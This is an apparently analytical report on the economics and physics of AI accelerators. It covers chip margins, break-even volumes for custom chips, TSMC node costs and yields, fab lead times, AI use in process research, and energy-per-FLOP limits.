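FLOP per dollar = FLOP per dollar of production cost × (1 − gross margin)

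If the margin fell from 80 to 50 percent, the last term would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, and FLOP per dollar would rise 2.5-fold, equal to more than two years of progress at the recent rate. The effect on a whole data centre would be much smaller. Bernstein estimates that the same capital would buy nearly 19 percent more racks if chips were sold at margins of about 50 percent.

But design cost doesn't seem to keep large companies from competing with Nvidia. At a 50 percent margin, a chip that costs $6,400 to make sells for $12,800. Using one instead of a $35,000 GPU would save a company $22,200, so a $500 million design would pay for itself after about 22,500 chips. Halving the design cost would lower that to about 11,300, but the largest AI companies buy many more than 22,500. If the chip did only half as much work as the GPU, the company would need about 106,000 chips to recover the $500 million.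 A good design therefore matters more to a new competitor than a cheap one, which fits the difficulties Microsoft and Meta have had with their own chips.

Companies also entered the market while design was getting more expensive. Kundojjala and colleagues report that tools for 3 nm chips cost three to five times as much as those for 28 nm. They also report that custom chips at the big cloud companies have created $15 billion to $20 billion of design activity that barely existed five years ago. Large demand for AI chips and the prospect of not paying Nvidia's margin probably attracted these companies.

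AI could still help new competitors in ways that a budget doesn't show. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala write in *The EDA Primer* (2026) that a third of the US semiconductor workforce is over 55 and that the industry can't hire verification engineers fast enough. A company with plenty of money but few engineers could gain a lot from agents that do some of this work. Software is the largest item in IBS's estimate, and buyers stay with Nvidia partly because its software is mature. AI that writes good kernels for a new chip, as Codex did for Jalapeño, makes it easier for buyers to switch to that chip.

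So far, more competition has not brought Nvidia's margin down to ordinary levels. Amazon has shipped more than a million of its own chips, according to AI News, and Google and Broadcom have begun selling TPUs to outside customers, according to Epoch AI. Reuters reported that OpenAI also saw its chip as a way to negotiate better terms with other suppliers. But *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) found in May that buyers cared more about getting computing capacity than about its cost. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract had risen 40 percent since October 2025.

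Shortages help explain this. A new chip company has to buy HBM, packaging and advanced wafers from mostly the same suppliers as Nvidia. While those suppliers are sold out, another chip design changes who gets the parts but doesn't increase the number of accelerators. Suppliers can also raise their prices and take some of the margin that Nvidia loses. Memory makers are already well placed to do this, since memory prices had risen sixfold in the year before Nishball and colleagues wrote.

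Nvidia has also charged less than it could. Capital cost per watt rises only from $37.40 for GB300 systems to $38.10 for Rubin systems, although performance per watt more than doubles. Nishball and colleagues found this puzzling and argued that buyers would accept higher prices. Nvidia could therefore raise its prices later, which would make progress look slower in a price series even if the chips kept improving as before.

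Thinner margins can also make technical progress look faster than it is. The GB200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 and offers 1.76 times the performance per dollar. Epoch AI puts the production cost of an H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but more memory, at $3,480. The B200, the same generation of chip as the GB200, costs about 1.8 times as much to make. Its performance per dollar of production cost is therefore only about 1.36 times as high. The remaining factor of 1.3, nearly half of the gain by this rough calculation, comes from a thinner margin. The cost estimates are uncertain, but they show why a forecaster measuring technical progress should hold the margin constant.

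Thinner margins lower the price for buyers but don't increase the computation from each wafer or watt. The saving is limited, since even eliminating an 80 percent margin would cut the price only to a fifth of its former level. Nvidia also pays for research from its margin, so very low margins could slow the development of later chips.

### Chips for narrow workloads

Specialised chips can bring a technical gain, but a buyer has to use enough of them to recover the design cost:

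break-even number of chips = one-off cost ÷ (s × P − p)

P is the price of a general chip, p is the price of a specialised one before design costs, and s is the number of general chips that each specialised one replaces. The table uses $20,000 for both prices so that margins don't affect the comparison.

| One-off cost | Break-even if s = 2 | Break-even if s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 25,000 chips | 125,000 chips |
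| $250 million | 12,500 chips | 62,500 chips |
| $50 million | 2,500 chips | 12,500 chips |

Cheap design has its clearest benefit here, because a workload that needs only a few thousand chips could justify its own hardware if AI cut the cost by nine-tenths. At the leading edge, the cost can't fall much below the figure in the last row, since $40 million of that figure would pay for masks.

But workloads this small have little effect on the average price of computing. Twenty specialised designs selling 5,000 chips each would total 100,000 chips, about 2 percent of Epoch's estimate of the number of Blackwell GPUs. If a tenth of all spending moved to chips with twice the performance per dollar, total computation would rise by 10 percent. Buyers would get that gain only once, unless designers kept finding new workloads to specialise in or widened the lead over general chips. The studies of Bitcoin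 and video chips suggest that such a lead comes mostly from the first switch to a different type of chip.

Large workloads can already justify designing specialised hardware without AI's help. Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025), in *Another Giant Leap*, describe Nvidia's Rubin CPX, a chip for prefill, the phase in which a language model reads its input. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth than decode, the phase in which the model generates its answer token by token. The chip can therefore use graphics memory instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the most expensive part of Nvidia's B200. Patel and colleagues argue that separating the two phases brings its full benefit only if each runs on its own kind of hardware.

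OpenAI made the opposite choice with Jalapeño, which uses the same chips for both prefill and decode. Shan and colleagues explain that the balance between reading input, reusing stored results and generating output has changed considerably as models moved from answering questions to reasoning and then to working as agents. A company that buys a fixed mix of prefill and decode chips may therefore end up with too many of one and too few of the other.

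### Following changes in AI models

Faster design could reduce that risk, since architects would not have to predict as far ahead. Suppose a specialised chip offers twice the performance per dollar of the general chips on sale when its design begins, and general chips then improve by 49 percent a year.

| Time from first design to delivery | Specialised chip's performance per dollar relative to new general chips |
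|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.9 times |
| 18 months | 1.1 times |
| 12 months | 1.3 times |

Cutting the wait from two years to one turns a small disadvantage into a useful lead. For a specialised chip, saving a year can therefore matter more than saving half the design budget. The calculation somewhat understates the specialised chip's lead, because designers can plan for a newer process node and newer memory from the start. But general chips sometimes improve much faster than average. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that early Rubin systems running DeepSeek R1 delivered five times the performance per dollar of GB200 systems. A specialised chip with three times the GB200's performance per dollar would be well behind Rubin on that model.

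Operators can also adapt general chips through software, which takes less time than developing a new chip. Nishball and colleagues found that three software techniques together raised the output of a B300 running DeepSeek R1 from about 1,000 to 14,000 tokens per second. One of the techniques runs prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs, so operators get part of the benefit of specialisation without buying different chips.

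In Epoch's model, a gigawatt data centre costs about $7 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts seven years, and about $13 billion a year if it lasts three. Specialised equipment that became useless after three years would therefore have to do nearly twice as much work each year to match the cost per unit of work of general equipment that lasted seven. AI could help design a replacement sooner, but the owner would still have to pay for the new chips.

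Companies still have strong commercial reasons to hurry. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that finishing a $200 million product in 18 months instead of 24 is worth more than $100 million. This figure is revenue for the seller, some of it taken from slower rivals, so it doesn't measure how much cheaper computing becomes.

### Cheaper design and the growth rate

Earlier design tools are the best precedent for a large effect. Semiconductor Engineering's *Avoiding A $7.7B Chip Design Cost* cites an estimate that a chip for portable devices cost about $40 million to design in 2011, but would have cost $7.7 billion without advances in design tools between 1993 and 2009. Hardly any company would have paid that, so the tools made whole categories of chips possible. AI could do the same for chips that are too expensive to design today.

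That reduction corresponds to productivity growth of about 39 percent a year for 16 years. AI tools would have to beat that pace to add to the historical trend in FLOP per dollar.

For chips that sell in large numbers, each successive halving of the design cost also saves less. If a design costs $500 million and a million chips are sold, the first halving saves $250 per chip, the second $125 and the third about $63. All further halvings together can't save more than another $63. Better designs don't face this limit. If AI added an extra 5 percent of computing power with every yearly generation, at the same price and on top of what engineers would have found, growth in FLOP per dollar would rise from 49 to about 56 percent a year.

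## Factory evidence: process technology, learning curves and delays

Designers can only arrange the transistors that factories can make. For decades, each new process node made transistors cheaper as well as smaller, so FLOP per dollar rose even when designs barely changed. Recent nodes still save much power, but transistors have almost stopped getting cheaper. Factories also need months of processing and years of practice, and better design software does little to shorten either.

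### What new process nodes deliver

TSMC publishes each node's gains relative to an earlier node. N5 is its 5 nm class, N3E is the main 3 nm version, and N2P is an improved 2 nm version. A16 and A14 come next, and A14 is due to enter volume production in 2028. The table draws on TSMC's descriptions, AnandTech's *TSMC's Roadmap at a Glance*, a compilation by Tom's Hardware and, for A14, TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

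| Step | Speed at equal power | Power at equal speed | Density, logic only | Density, mixed chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 to N3E | +20% | −30% or better | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| N3E to N2P | +18% | −36% | 1.2× | 1.15× |
| N2P to A16 | +8 to 10% | −15 to 20% | not given | 1.07 to 1.10× |
| N2 to A14 | +10 to 15% | −25 to 30% | just over 1.2× | nearly 1.2× |

The speed and power columns are alternatives. A designer can run the same circuit faster at the same power, or at the same speed with less power, but can't get both gains in full. The mixed chip is 50 percent logic, 30 percent on-chip memory and 20 percent analog circuits.

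Wafer prices are less certain, because TSMC negotiates them privately. Epoch AI puts a 5 nm wafer at about $17,500 and a 3 nm wafer at about $20,000. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) gives about $30,000 for 2 nm, but reports two conflicting prices for 3 nm: $20,000, and $25,000 to $27,000. With a price and a density, a reader can work out what happens to the cost of a transistor:

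relative cost per transistor = (new wafer price ÷ old wafer price) ÷ density gain

| Step | Wafer price | Change per transistor, mixed chip | Change per transistor, logic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm to 3 nm, low 3 nm price | $17,500 to $20,000 | −12% | −29% |
| 5 nm to 3 nm, high 3 nm price | $17,500 to $26,000 | +14% | −7% |
| 3 nm to 2 nm, low 3 nm price | $20,000 to $30,000 | +30% | +25% |
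| 3 nm to 2 nm, high 3 nm price | $26,000 to $30,000 | 0% | −4% |
| 5 nm to 2 nm | $17,500 to $30,000 | +15% | −11% |

The last row does not depend on the disputed 3 nm price. Over two full nodes, a transistor became somewhere between 11 percent cheaper and 15 percent more expensive, assuming the new node wastes no more of each wafer than the old one. This broadly fits an analysis, cited in Sims's *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, that found no fall in cost per transistor for more than a decade.

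Later nodes may not lower the cost per transistor either. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* mentions a rumoured price of $45,000 for an A16 wafer. At that price, each transistor would cost 36 to 40 percent more than on N2P. A14 wafers would have to sell for about $36,000 or less to keep the cost per transistor from rising above N2's.

Chip companies keep moving to new nodes mainly to get more computing from each watt. Going from N5 to N2P gives about 2.2 times as much work per watt at the same speed. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14* reports a 4.2-fold gain in efficiency between the 7 nm node of 2018 and A14, or about 15 percent a year. The added cost of the silicon is small by comparison. If the two dies of a B200 came from $30,000 wafers instead of $17,000 ones, the chip would cost about $870 more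 to make, or 2.5 percent of a $35,000 price. By the breakdown in the previous section, a 36 percent cut in power could save at most 12 percent of a data centre's yearly cost. The actual saving would be smaller, because the memory and network wouldn't save as much power as the processor.

Still, 15 percent a year is far below the 49 percent a year at which FLOP per dollar has been growing. The rest has to come from design, number formats, software or prices. If transistor costs stop falling, design accounts for a larger share of the remaining progress, but the stall doesn't make design improve faster.

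### On-chip memory that barely shrinks

The gap between the two density columns is mostly due to SRAM, the fast memory on the processor die next to the arithmetic units. AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node* notes that SRAM and analog circuits hardly shrink any more.

The published densities allow a rough estimate of how little memory and analog circuits shrink. From N5 to N3E, the logic half of the mixed chip shrinks from 50 to 31 percent of the original chip's area, while the whole chip shrinks to 77 percent. Memory and analog circuits must therefore still take up about 46 of their original 50 percent. Their area falls by about 9 percent, compared with 38 percent for logic. In the step to 2 nm, memory and analog circuits shrink by nearly the same 9 percent.

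Accelerators use a lot of SRAM because fetching data from outside the die takes time and energy. A design with more memory than the mixed chip gains less density from a new node, but its maker still pays the full increase in wafer price. Architects can respond by putting some of the memory on a separate die made on an older, cheaper node, or by reorganising the computation to need less memory. AI could help with both, and simulators can test many arrangements without a factory. But splitting a chip into more dies also uses more advanced packaging, which is scarce.

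### Shortages in packaging, memory and wafers

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in July 2026 that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. He welcomed a rival packaging method because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. According to Epoch AI, the supply of CoWoS packaging grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 at the end of 2025, with about 100,000 expected at the end of 2026.

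The market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) roughly doubled from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. The shortages of HBM and 3 nm capacity are linked because memory makers now compete with chip designers for some of the same wafers. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei listed the base dies of HBM stacks among the uses of 3 nm capacity. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) reports that 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month at 3 nm didn't meet demand.

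Lithography machines seem less of a constraint in the near term. TSMC's finance chief said on a call in July that he expected no bottlenecks in the company's expansion plans, because it works with toolmakers well in advance. An analyst on the same call said ASML had just announced more capacity for 2028. A company that suddenly decided to double its orders would probably find the machines harder to get.

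Shortages have pushed up prices on nodes that are several years old. 董's *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？* reports rises of up to 15 percent for some 3 nm wafers in mid-2026, with a further 5 to 10 percent planned for 2 nm, 3 nm and 5 nm by early 2027. A 3 nm wafer subject to both rises at the top of the range would cost 26.5 percent more for the same number of transistors. Shilov's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (2026) reports that customers who want more than their original volume may have to pay another 10 to 15 percent. By November, Taiwanese chip designers had begun to receive notices of the increases, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026).

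When packaging limits the number of accelerators, a smaller die with the same performance saves wafers but doesn't produce more packages. A chip that does 10 percent more work per package, however, raises the industry's total output of computation by 10 percent. That gain may not lower prices for buyers until supply catches up with demand, which Wei expected to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030.

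### Learning curves

Factories usually get cheaper with practice. Economists describe this with a learning curve:

cost = a · N^(−b)

Here N is the number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how quickly cost falls with experience. Each doubling of N multiplies cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate, 1 − 2^(−b), is the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling. If costs fall by 20 percent per doubling, b is about 0.32.

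| Learning rate | b | Output needed to cut cost by 20% | Output needed to halve cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 4.3 times | 96 times |
| 20% | 0.32 | 2 times | 8.6 times |
| 30% | 0.51 | 1.5 times | 3.8 times |

A learning rate of 20 percent is realistic for semiconductors. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied seven generations of memory chips made between 1974 and 1992 and found an average of 20 percent. A company learned about three times as much from each additional chip it made as from one made by a rival. They found that experience with one generation carried over only weakly to the next, so manufacturers had to do much of their learning again each time.

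Because costs fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative output, learning slows unless annual output keeps growing. Epoch AI's estimates imply that TSMC shipped about 0.7 million 3 nm wafers in 2024 and 1.3 million in 2025. Excluding the small number made before 2024, cumulative output rose 2.8-fold in 2025, which at a 20 percent learning rate would cut the cost of a wafer by 28 percent. At the 2026 rate of about two million wafers a year, cumulative output would double by the end of 2026, cutting the cost by another 20 percent. If production stayed at that rate, the next 20 percent cut would take two years, and the one after that would take four.

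Buyers may not benefit from these cost reductions. By this estimate, the cost of a 3 nm wafer fell considerably in 2025 and 2026, yet its price rose. TSMC's gross margin reached 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Its margin on 3 nm was due to reach the company average only in the second half of 2026, nearly four years after production began, and the steep increase in 2 nm output was expected to lower the overall margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the same period. Practice only partly explains why margins start low on a new node and rise later. Accountants also charge the cost of new equipment against the first several years of production, so a young node looks unprofitable even if its engineers learn quickly.

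### Yield on a new node

Much of the learning is about yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. In the simplest model, defects land at random and one is enough to ruin a die:

yield = e^(−A·D)

A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI assumes between 40 and 70 percent of the B200's dies work, most likely about 60 percent. Each die covers about 8 cm², so those yields correspond to the defect rates in the table. The last column gives the yield of a much smaller die, closer in size to a phone chip.

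| Defects per cm² | Yield of an 8 cm² die | Yield of a 1 cm² die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.115 | 40% | 89% |
| 0.064 | 60% | 94% |
| 0.045 | 70% | 96% |

Between the first row and the last, the number of good large dies per wafer rises by 75 percent, while the number of good small dies rises by only 7 percent. Accelerator makers therefore have much more to gain than phone makers do from waiting for a node to mature.

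Early yield figures can mislead for the same reason. TSMC reported in July 2026 that a 256-megabit SRAM test circuit on A14 yielded close to 90 percent, which is good progress for a node two years from volume production. But such a circuit is tiny. If it covers 0.1 cm², the same rate of fatal defects would leave practically no working dies of 8 cm², so most of the improvement needed for large chips is still to come.

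Design software can't supply this experience, because much of what engineers have to learn isn't in the layout file. Particles contaminate a chamber, a machine drifts out of adjustment, or a film deposited in one step cracks a hundred steps later. Engineers find such faults by processing wafers, measuring them and tracing each failure to its cause. TSMC starts its newest nodes in Taiwan because production has to work closely with its research teams, which suggests that this knowledge is hard to transfer in a file.

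However, designers can make a chip less sensitive to defects. If half of an 8 cm² die consists of identical cores, making one of them a spare raises the share of usable dies from 60 to about 75 percent at 0.064 defects per cm², because the chip still works with one defective core. Chip companies already include spare cores, so AI could add only what engineers have missed. Designers can also make the die smaller. Shrinking an 8 cm² die by 5 percent gives about 8 percent more usable dies, because more fit on the wafer and each is less likely to have a defect.

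Some improvements require designers and process engineers to work together. TSMC's A13, due in 2029, prints A14 designs at 97 percent of their original width and height, which saves 6 percent of the area (0.97² is 0.94). Customers can reuse their A14 circuits because the design rules stay compatible. AI that could predict which layout patterns will print badly might let a fab introduce such shrinks sooner, or help it choose test circuits that locate a fault faster. That would raise b, the learning-curve exponent, because engineers would learn more from each wafer.

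### How long factories take

Making a wafer can involve up to 1,400 steps, according to EMSNow, a news site for electronics manufacturers. Those steps, and the work before and after them, limit how quickly any new idea can reach customers.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Processing a wafer | 12 weeks on average, 14 to 20 for advanced nodes |
| Assembly and final testing | 4 to 8 weeks |
| Perfecting production of a chip for high volume | About 24 weeks |
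| Building a fab | 1.6 to 2.2 years, or 2 to 3 according to TSMC |
| Bringing a new fab to full output | 1 to 2 years |
| Developing a node, building capacity and reaching high volume | 5 to 7 years |

The assembly figure comes from ECIA, a trade association for component distributors. *GATE* uses the shorter estimate for building a fab, which comes from research published in 2021. The last two rows come from TSMC's calls with investors. Construction is only part of the delay. TSMC's second fab in Arizona was fully built by April 2026, but the company didn't expect volume production there until the second half of 2027. Converting existing lines can be quicker, and TSMC has been switching some of its 5 nm machines to 3 nm.

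A change to a process or material also means qualifying the product again. A common reliability test runs sample chips hot for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, to provoke failures that would otherwise take years to appear. Engineers can test many samples at once, but this doesn't shorten the test, and a failure means another round in the fab.

### A chip designed in six months

Suppose AI cuts the time needed to design an accelerator from 24 months to 6, and everything in the factories stays the same. Suppose also that the first wafers, packaging and testing take six months, and that reaching volume production takes another six.

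| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 24 months | 6 months |
| Manufacturing and testing the first chips | 6 months | 6 months |
| Ramp-up to volume | 6 months | 6 months |
| Total | 36 months | 18 months |

Cutting design time from 24 months to 6 makes design four times as fast. If the remaining work still takes 12 months, the whole project falls from 36 months to 18, which is only twice as fast. Even instant design would leave those 12 months. A four-month respin would raise the totals to 40 and 22 months and reduce the speed-up to 1.8 times. OpenAI's Jalapeño fits this pattern. It went from first RTL to tape-out in nine months, but its deployment was planned for about 22 months after first RTL.

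An 18-month head start would give buyers a one-time gain of 82 percent more computation per dollar at a given date, if computation per dollar grows 49 percent a year and everything that makes a new chip better arrives 18 months sooner. But new nodes and memory arrive on their suppliers' schedules. If factories and memory makers supply a third of the growth, the head start applies only to the remaining two-thirds, and the one-time gain is 49 percent.

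Faster design does not speed up delivery of a chip that needs a node still in development. Volume production on A14, for example, starts in 2028 however early the layout is ready. A faster team can instead start the design later and plan for newer AI models.

The cycle times in this example also limit how fast the chip-technology feedback loop can run. Five years allows 1.7 cycles at 36 months each, 3.3 at 18 months, or five if design were instant. Companies can overlap projects, but no project can benefit from AI that runs on chips the factory hasn't delivered yet.

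### AI inside the fab

The calculation above assumes that the factories stay the same, but AI is starting to be used in them too. The best-known example is computational lithography. The features on a modern chip are so small that light blurs them, so software calculates distorted mask shapes that print as the intended ones. Nvidia announced in 2023 that its cuLitho software ran this calculation about 40 times as fast on GPUs, and that a mask that had taken two weeks could be ready overnight. TSMC has since adopted it. Most of the 40-fold speedup came from better hardware and programming, though Nvidia credited generative AI with a further doubling of speed in 2024. Saving two weeks is useful in a schedule of many months, but faster calculation also makes more accurate mask shapes practical, which could matter more in the long run.

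In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik and colleagues (2023) at the equipment maker Lam Research tested AI on process development. They built a simulated plasma-etching machine, charged imaginary money for each trial, and asked engineers and algorithms to find settings that would cut a hole of the right shape. The best engineer reached the target for about $105,000. Algorithms working alone rarely beat that, because they wasted trials on hopeless settings. When the engineer did the early work and an algorithm took over for the fine adjustments, the cost fell by about half. The algorithms were given no information about the physics of etching, so a current AI model might need less help at the start. But the test covered only one of the many hundreds of steps in making a chip, and the simulator left out the drift and contamination that make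 real machines hard to tune.

Defect detection has larger data sets. Wu, Jang and Chen (2015) trained a program to recognise patterns of failed dies on wafer maps, such as rings or scratches, that point to a particular fault in the fab. It classified 94.6 percent of the maps correctly, but about 85 percent of the labelled maps in the collection they released have no pattern, so a program that always answered "none" would score about 85 percent on those. Accuracy on old wafer maps also doesn't measure how many weeks sooner engineers find the cause of a fault, which is what matters to a fab.

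The gap between prediction and experiment is even wider in materials research. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant and colleagues (2023) used AI to predict about 380,000 stable crystals. Laboratories had independently made 736 of them. A chip material must also form an even film at a temperature that doesn't damage the rest of the wafer, stick to the materials around it and last for years. AI can greatly shorten the list of candidates, but a fab still has to test those that remain.

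### Thinking and waiting in process research

How much AI could speed up process research depends on how much of the research time is spent thinking and how much is spent waiting for wafers. Forethought points out that hardware experiments have to happen in the physical world.

Suppose engineers need 12 rounds of experiments to get a process working. Each round takes 16 weeks in the fab and four weeks of analysis and planning, so the project takes 240 weeks, or 4.6 years.

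| Change | Duration |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6 years |
| AI makes analysis and planning instant | 3.7 years |
| AI chooses experiments well enough to halve the number of rounds | 2.3 years |
| Both | 1.8 years |

Choosing better experiments saves half the time, while thinking faster saves only a fifth. The result from Lam's simulator suggests that the number of trials can be halved for a single step, but it doesn't show that this is possible for a whole process. Real teams also reduce the waiting by testing parts of the process separately and by trying several variants at once on different wafers. An AI that could plan and interpret thousands of variants would learn more from each round of experiments, as long as the fab had wafers and machines to spare. During a shortage, TSMC could otherwise sell the wafers it uses for research.

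According to TSMC, a new node takes five to seven years, and building a fab and bringing it to full output takes three to five. The research takes longer than the roughly two-year difference if, as is likely, fab work overlaps with development. Even if AI did all the research instantly, a node that needed a new fab would still take three to five years to reach full output. Changes that work in existing fabs avoid most of that wait, so AI process research would probably show up first as higher yields, more wafers from the same machines and small shrinks like A13.

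## Physical limits on computing per joule and per dollar

Better transistors let a chip do more computation per joule, but physics limits how much more. This also limits FLOP per dollar, because buyers would have to pay for electricity even if chips were free. Some forecasts of how cheap computing could eventually become therefore start from FLOP per joule.

### Where a chip's energy goes

A chip uses most of its energy to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. Moving data to and from memory is mainly a matter of wires too, only longer ones. To send a 1 along a wire, the chip has to charge the whole wire to its supply voltage, which takes

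energy = ½ × capacitance × voltage²

On-chip wires have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). CMOS is the type of transistor circuit in practically all current chips. At 0.7 volts, sending a bit 1 mm takes about 0.05 picojoules (pJ, 10⁻¹² joules), and sending it 10 mm takes ten times as much.

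Transistors need less energy per switch as they shrink, but the capacitance of a centimetre of wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Wires accounted for about half of the switching energy in a 2004 study, and their share has probably grown since.

Some current also leaks through transistors that aren't switching. If the H100's 80 billion transistors were an older, flat type, leakage alone could draw 520 watts. FinFETs, which came from advances in manufacturing rather than chip design, are transistors with a raised channel that the gate surrounds on three sides. By the same calculation, they can reduce leakage to about 0.01 watts.

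The table gives energy figures for Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. The figures come from *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a model that predicts how much energy AI hardware uses.

| Operation with 16-bit numbers | Energy |
|---|---|
| One FLOP in a tensor core | 0.7 pJ |
| One FLOP in a general-purpose unit | 13 pJ |
| Reading a number from memory beside the core | 25 pJ |
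| Reading a number from the chip's shared cache | 75 pJ |
| Sending a number to another GPU | 128 pJ |
| Reading a number from HBM | 210 pJ |

Reading a number from HBM takes 300 times as much energy as one tensor-core operation. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.52 pJ per operation and 187 pJ per 16-bit number read for the H100, a ratio of about 360. Both ratios come from the same group's measurements, so they don't confirm each other independently.

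The memory and its link use only about a third of the energy in the A100's HBM figure. Moving the data across the GPU's die uses the rest, and architects have more control over that part.

### What a better architecture can save

Chip designers can reduce the energy spent moving data by putting it closer to the circuits that use it, fetching it less often, or doing more work each time it arrives. But at a given voltage, the energy needed to send a signal along a 1 mm wire depends on the wire's capacitance, which is determined by the factory's materials and wire spacing. Designers can lower the voltage somewhat, but the transistors then switch more slowly and eventually stop working reliably.

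The possible savings are large when a language model generates text, because the chip uses each weight it reads for only one multiplication and one addition per token. On an H100, reading a 16-bit weight takes 187 pJ, and the two operations take about 1 pJ. If the chip serves 180 users at once, it can read the weight once for all of them, and the arithmetic then uses as much energy as the memory access. Storing the weight in 4 bits would cut the read energy to about 47 pJ.

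Chips also waste some of their arithmetic. Tensor cores work on blocks of a fixed size, so a chip serving only a few users has to fill the rest of each block with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that an A100 can do up to 64 times as many operations as the model needs, and that this padding can use a fifth of the energy that depends on activity. OpenAI's Jalapeño supports smaller blocks, so it needs less padding. Shan and colleagues also credit Jalapeño's simple on-chip network and memory system with large power savings over Nvidia's and Google's chips.

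A memory that uses more energy per bit can reduce the energy used per token. Karfakis and colleagues simulated a large model on GPUs with either HBM or GDDR7, a cheaper memory that sits on the circuit board. GDDR7 needs 1.4 times as much energy per bit, but each simulated GPU had 128 GB of it instead of 40 GB of HBM, so it could serve more users at once. The GDDR7 system produced up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule when users accepted slow responses, but HBM was 12 to 15 percent better when they wanted fast ones.

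Reading data also takes much more energy when the memory is farther from the processor. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), reading 64 bits from memory outside the chip took 1,300 to 2,600 pJ in the 45 nm era. DDR5, the memory in current servers, still takes about 1,300 pJ. HBM takes 250 to 450 pJ, largely because it sits beside the processor.

### The Landauer limit

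There is also a minimum energy for losing information. An AND gate takes two bits and returns one. If the result is 0, three different inputs could have produced it, so the gate has destroyed some information about its inputs. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit must release at least this much heat:

energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which omits the factor of ln 2, but this has little effect on their estimate.) Reading one bit from HBM3e, the memory in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, takes 3.44 picojoules, more than a billion times the limit.

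Practical transistors can't reach this minimum, because heat would keep randomly flipping their bits. Ho and colleagues expect that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times as much energy.

### An estimate for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient conventional chips could become if engineers optimised everything for energy. They add the energy of the transistors to that of the wires:

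energy per FLOP = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

N is the number of transistors that switch for each FLOP, and each switch charges one wire. The calculation is for 4-bit numbers. The last column of the table is a rough judgement about whether factories or chip designers have more influence.

| Quantity | Assumed range at the limit | Mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Factories |
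| N, switches per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | Designers |
| c, wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per cm | Factories |
| L, wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nm | Factories, partly designers |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Factories, partly designers |

The range for N comes from a circuit of about 300 transistors that multiplies two 4-bit integers. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each multiplication, N is 30. The upper end allows for control circuits and other overhead.

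The low end of the range for wire length is optimistic because it assumes a spacing of 2.5 nm between transistor gates, compared with 48 nm on the 3 nm node. The industry's roadmap puts the spacing at 38 nm in 2037. The lowest voltages are also uncertain, since some researchers think practical chips need at least 0.5 volts.

At the logarithmic midpoint of each range, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per FLOP. Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations of values from the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way, so a limit of 10¹⁵ or 2 × 10¹⁶ would also be unsurprising.

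The estimate leaves out most of the energy for moving data, because Ho and colleagues treat the short wires inside an arithmetic unit as typical of the whole chip. At the estimated limit, one FLOP takes about 0.0002 pJ. At that rate, a chip using HBM3e would have to do about 16,000 operations per bit read for arithmetic to use as much energy as memory. The estimate is therefore better read as a limit on arithmetic than as a forecast for a complete accelerator.

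### How far current chips are from the limit

Jalapeño's peak speed with 4-bit numbers is 13.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 700 watts, or 1.9 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. One of the two processor dies in Nvidia's Rubin reaches 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, depending on its power setting, according to figures from Shan and colleagues.

To compare other number formats, Ho and colleagues assume that the minimum energy grows with the square of the number's length in bits. The limit on computing per joule for 8-bit numbers is then a quarter of the 4-bit limit, and for 16-bit numbers it is a sixteenth.

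| Chip and format | FLOP per joule | Estimated limit | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 210× |
| H100, 8-bit | 2.8 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 410× |
| Jalapeño, 8-bit | 4.9 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 240× |
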